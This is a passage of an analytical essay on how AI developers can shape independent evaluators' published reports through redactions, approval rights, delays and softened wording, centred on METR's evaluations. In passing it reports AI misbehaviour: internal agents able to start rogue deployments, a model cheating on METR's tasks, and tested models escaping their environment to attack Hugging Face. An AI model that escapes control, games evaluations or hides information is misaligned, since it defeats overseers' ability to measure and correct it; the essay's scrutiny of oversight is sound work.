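Reviewers with no commercial interest also disagree about secrecy. For its 2006 report *Managing Sensitive Information*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 classified documents from the defense secretary's office. It questioned the classification decisions in 29 of them, or 26%. It usually objected that officials had treated similar information differently within a document, or had classified some information that did not seem to meet the criteria. The auditors did not choose the documents at random, so the 26% may not hold for the rest of the Pentagon.

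A larger audit the same year covered records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. The Information Security Oversight Office (2006), which supervises the classification system, checked 1,353 of them. It judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. By its standard, officials were clearly wrong to withdraw about a quarter of the sample, but most of the sample should not have been public in the first place.

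Both error rates are well below the 50% to 90% that Justice Gorsuch quoted from former officials, though still high for people applying written rules. An auditor can be mistaken too, so the two rates measure how often a second reader disagreed with the first. They also cover only documents that somebody had decided to withhold, so they don't measure how often reviewers publish something dangerous that nobody later notices.

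The bird flu board's 12-to-6 vote gives a rough idea of how much experts agree about dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for harm as well as good. Two of those 18 voters picked at random would have a 53% chance of having voted the same way, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The board was unanimous about the other paper, so its members could agree on an easier case. Two papers are far too few to give an error rate for this kind of review.

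The closest evidence from AI, METR's review of the five redactions in February 2026, is more encouraging. METR questioned two of the labels but accepted the redactions, except that it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Perhaps reviewers find it easier to agree on what to remove than on why. But METR saw which passages Anthropic wanted to remove before forming a view, and people tend to accept a decision that looks reasonable.

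A better test would give two reviewers identical unmarked copies and compare their choices. Suppose each of them withholds 20 of 200 passages, and they choose 11 of the same ones. They also agree to publish 171, so they agree about 182 passages, or 91%. That sounds excellent, but two reviewers who each withheld 10% of the passages at random would agree about 82% of the time, because most passages are harmless and both would usually publish them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

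kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these reviewers' agreement is halfway between the two. They disagreed about 18 of the 29 passages that at least one of them wanted to withhold. A third reviewer could read those 18 in an afternoon, preferably without knowing which ones the developer had asked to remove.

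## How developer pressure shifts the line

Even reviewers with nothing at stake disagree about what to withhold. AI evaluators are also under pressure, because a developer can refuse to work again with anyone who resists its redactions. An evaluator can therefore understand the definitions, ask sensible questions about every passage and still publish a report that is more favorable to the developer than the evidence justifies.

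The best evidence of how this happens is the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which METR described the pressures on its own work.

### The terms in 2025 and 2026

The Frontier Risk Report assessed whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

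The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. But any company could have left silently before approving the release of its information, and each could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself.

METR had less freedom when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, because OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI cites the report as an example of work published after such a review. Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions in an online comment. METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI six days before publication. Sato wrote that these redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.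 Rivals might learn something from long extracts of a model's reasoning. It is harder to see why the context about the interim report had to stay private, though there may have been a good reason.

The 2026 terms were better because a company could no longer refuse to approve a conclusion it disliked, though it could still remove facts that supported the conclusion, or withdraw. The improvement did not extend to all of METR's other work. Five weeks later, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text.

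### Relabelling a bad result

Suppose that, in the invented evaluation of a model that breaks into networks, the developer dislikes the sentence "The safeguards do not reliably stop it." The contract doesn't let the developer remove a sentence for being embarrassing, but it does protect confidential results, and this result is confidential because the evaluators tested an early version that the developer never released. When the developer raises this, the evaluators have to agree. They haven't had to apply the definition of security-sensitive detail, because nobody has claimed that the sentence would help an attacker.

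The terms of the Frontier Risk Report let a company redact non-public information without showing that its release would do harm. A company worried about its reputation could also have its name removed from a finding without explaining why. METR does not list which facts the companies redacted or anonymised, so readers can't tell how often reputation was the reason.

Who reviews a draft also matters. A security engineer can judge whether a sentence would help an attacker. A communications department exists largely to protect a company's reputation, so it is an odd choice to check for confidential information, though OpenAI's communications staff may also have been coordinating an announcement. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve conclusions about risk.

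### Negotiating a sentence until it is vague

A developer that can't remove a sentence can ask for changes to it. The same invented sentence might go through three drafts:

1. "The safeguards do not reliably stop the model."
2. "The safeguards do not stop the model in every case."
3. "The safeguards reduce the risk but, like all safeguards, have limits."

All three drafts could be true. An evaluator who compares each draft with the one before will see a small, perhaps reasonable change, but a hospital that reads only the third may well buy the model. The evaluator should compare the latest draft with the first.

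METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report led to no changes in its conclusions, takeaways or tone. The published report partly supports this, since it includes unflattering findings. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. But outsiders have not seen the earlier drafts, so they can't check whether those were harsher.

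### Delay and haste

A developer can also ask for more time to check a finding. One such request is usually reasonable, but after several, the developer may have released a new model and can say that the finding concerns an old one.

The Frontier Risk Report covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR published it nine weeks after that period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so a warning about them was losing value during the delay. METR does not blame the companies for the delay, and writing four private reports would have taken time.

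Approval was quick in an earlier case. METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on November 14, 2025, and published the report on November 19. But the testing itself was rushed. On November 12, two days before the draft went to OpenAI, the company told METR that a bug might have affected the version being tested and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. There is no sign that OpenAI planned this, but rushed evaluators have less time to find results that would embarrass the developer.

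A developer can also use a schedule to narrow what it asks of a reviewer. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to make it more dangerous. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that would improve the tests or add new ones, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations within those limits. The deadline makes sense just before a launch, but it rules out any recommendation that would take longer, however serious the problem. METR published the limits, so readers could at least take them into account.

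### Claims left out before anyone objects

METR acknowledged that the Frontier Risk Report omits some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR also said it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety, and that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected both the project's design and smaller judgments along the way.

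Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, but evaluators may set a lower standard for flattering claims. Suppose they have 20 borderline claims with equally good evidence, 10 favourable to the company and 10 unfavourable. If they drop two favourable claims and eight unfavourable ones, readers will see eight favourable claims and two unfavourable ones. Each remaining claim is as well supported as before, but the report as a whole is much too favourable. METR does not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard, though it may well have done so.

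The decision to avoid comparisons has some justification, because evaluators find more flaws in a company that gives them more access. But it also protects whichever of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and people choosing between their products would want to know which one that was.

METR also admits that it had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Concessions that are each sensible can add up to an unreasonable total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company wants to remove 20 passages. The report is worth 100 points to the public without them, and each passage would add 3 points. If the evaluators contest a passage, there is a 95% chance that the company gives in and a 5% chance that it walks out, leaving the public with no report. Contesting one passage gives the report an expected value of 0.95 × 103, or about 98 points, which is less than the 100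 points from conceding. The same is true of each of the other passages, so the evaluators concede all 20.

If evaluators contest all 20 passages at once and the chance of a walkout rises to 30%, the expected value is 0.7 × 160 = 112 points, which is better than conceding. Evaluators may therefore do better to settle the redaction rules before the work begins than to argue about one passage at a time. METR's silent exit option made the problem worse, because a company could walk out without outsiders noticing. The published report names four participants, and readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left.

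METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. The main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to shut down. That was worrying, but METR applied it to the industry as a whole, so no company had a special reason to resist it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, is better evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a particular company. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

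### What a redaction statement adds

METR's main defence against these pressures is the redaction statement. The one-sentence statement on the Frontier Risk Report was the mildest kind, since it reported no important gaps beyond those noted in the text. When something important is missing, METR can note the gap where it occurs or issue what it calls a "qualified" statement. The statement on its November 2026 study of Anthropic was much more serious, because most of the best evidence was missing.

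These statements make hiding a bad result less attractive to a company. A company that removes an important failure would otherwise leave readers with a clean report, but with a qualified statement, readers get a public warning that something important is missing, and they may imagine something worse than the truth. The company might then prefer to publish a less detailed version of the result.

But a qualified statement is embarrassing for the developer, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason not to issue one. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark those redactions. Readers might have judged some of them differently. For example, a fact that hardly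 affects a conclusion about the whole industry could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust one company's monitoring.

A redaction statement also covers only information that the evaluator knew and the company removed. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances about five of its key assumptions, including that training had given the model no reason to hide relevant information. METR did not independently verify these assurances and told readers so. Even if one of them had been wrong, METR could still have honestly written that nothing important was missing.

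In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what they learned about the attack during six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from gaps noted in the text. This told readers that the investigators had disclosed any redaction they considered important, but not what they would have found with more time.

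### Whether METR can hold the line

In his September essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR roughly an employee's access to Anthropic. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, said flatly that it is not.

Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

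The financial objections vary in strength. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses free tokens that Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant, which METR received through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but this rule does not cover investors. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without the grant.

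Evaluators disagree about whether refusing payment helps them resist pressure from developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in larger and better-established industries. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator may still want another contract, and needs permission to test the next unreleased model even if it works unpaid.

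Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a company can't opt out of legally required oversight. Gyges lists this problem last and calls it perhaps the least important, but it matters most for deciding what to publish. Even if METR were scrupulously honest, had no friends at Anthropic and paid for its own tokens, it would still have a reason to avoid a fight over a redaction.

METR concedes much of this. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It conceded something similar about the Frontier Risk Report. METR had already told its own readers not to think of its work as comparable to bank supervision, although Gyges accuses it of failing to correct Amodei when he made that comparison.

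METR defends voluntary access by arguing that it puts more evidence before the public. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that access to four companies' internal models and private information let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. In another example, the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page account (Fortune, 2026). Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not obliged to publish so much detail.

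Both sides can be right, because they are comparing METR with different alternatives. METR's reports are a large improvement on companies grading themselves, even with some unflattering claims missing. But METR's presence could do harm if it persuades legislators that nobody needs an auditor whom companies can't dismiss. Illinois passed its audit requirement while METR was publishing these reports, which is some evidence that voluntary evaluation does not prevent stronger rules. Gyges's warning applies best to people who cite METR's work as though it were an audit.

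### What outsiders can check

Some attempts to move the line leave traces that an outsider can find, while others leave none.

| Issue | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the text | Whether the published terms gave the company a veto | Whether the company kept to an informal promise not to use it |
| Missing material | Marked gaps and the redaction statement | Whether the unmarked gaps mattered |
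| The result itself | Tests on the version that anyone can use | Tests on private versions, and what the company told the evaluator |
| Timing | The dates of the tests, the model's release and the report | Who caused a delay |
| Wording | Whether the conclusion fits the published evidence | Whether an earlier draft was harsher |
| Claims left out | Almost nothing | Whether the evaluator was as strict with flattering claims |

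OpenAI had the most power over the METR findings about GPT-5.6 Sol that were hardest for outsiders to check. Someone who doubts the findings can give the public version of the model similar tasks and count how often it cheats. METR was also free to publish whatever depended only on public information, so OpenAI could gain little by suppressing a result that others could reproduce. But outsiders could not repeat METR's tests on a special "railfree" version of the model, or read the unedited reasoning that OpenAI let METR see.

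The right-hand column depends partly on an evaluator's character. METR volunteered most of what is known about the pressure on it, which is a good reason to trust its staff. But a less candid evaluator could have accepted the same terms, made the same concessions and published a report that looked more independent because it didn't disclose them.

It also depends on an evaluator's position, which is easier to change. Evaluators could announce the participants at the start, so that nobody could leave silently, and set a publication date before they know the results. They could also give a regulator their first draft to compare with the published version, so that it could ask about any sentence that had become vaguer. Some companies would refuse to take part on those terms. METR offered companies a silent exit in its first exercise partly because it relies on good relationships with them. METR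 lists a second exercise, carried out between August and October 2026.
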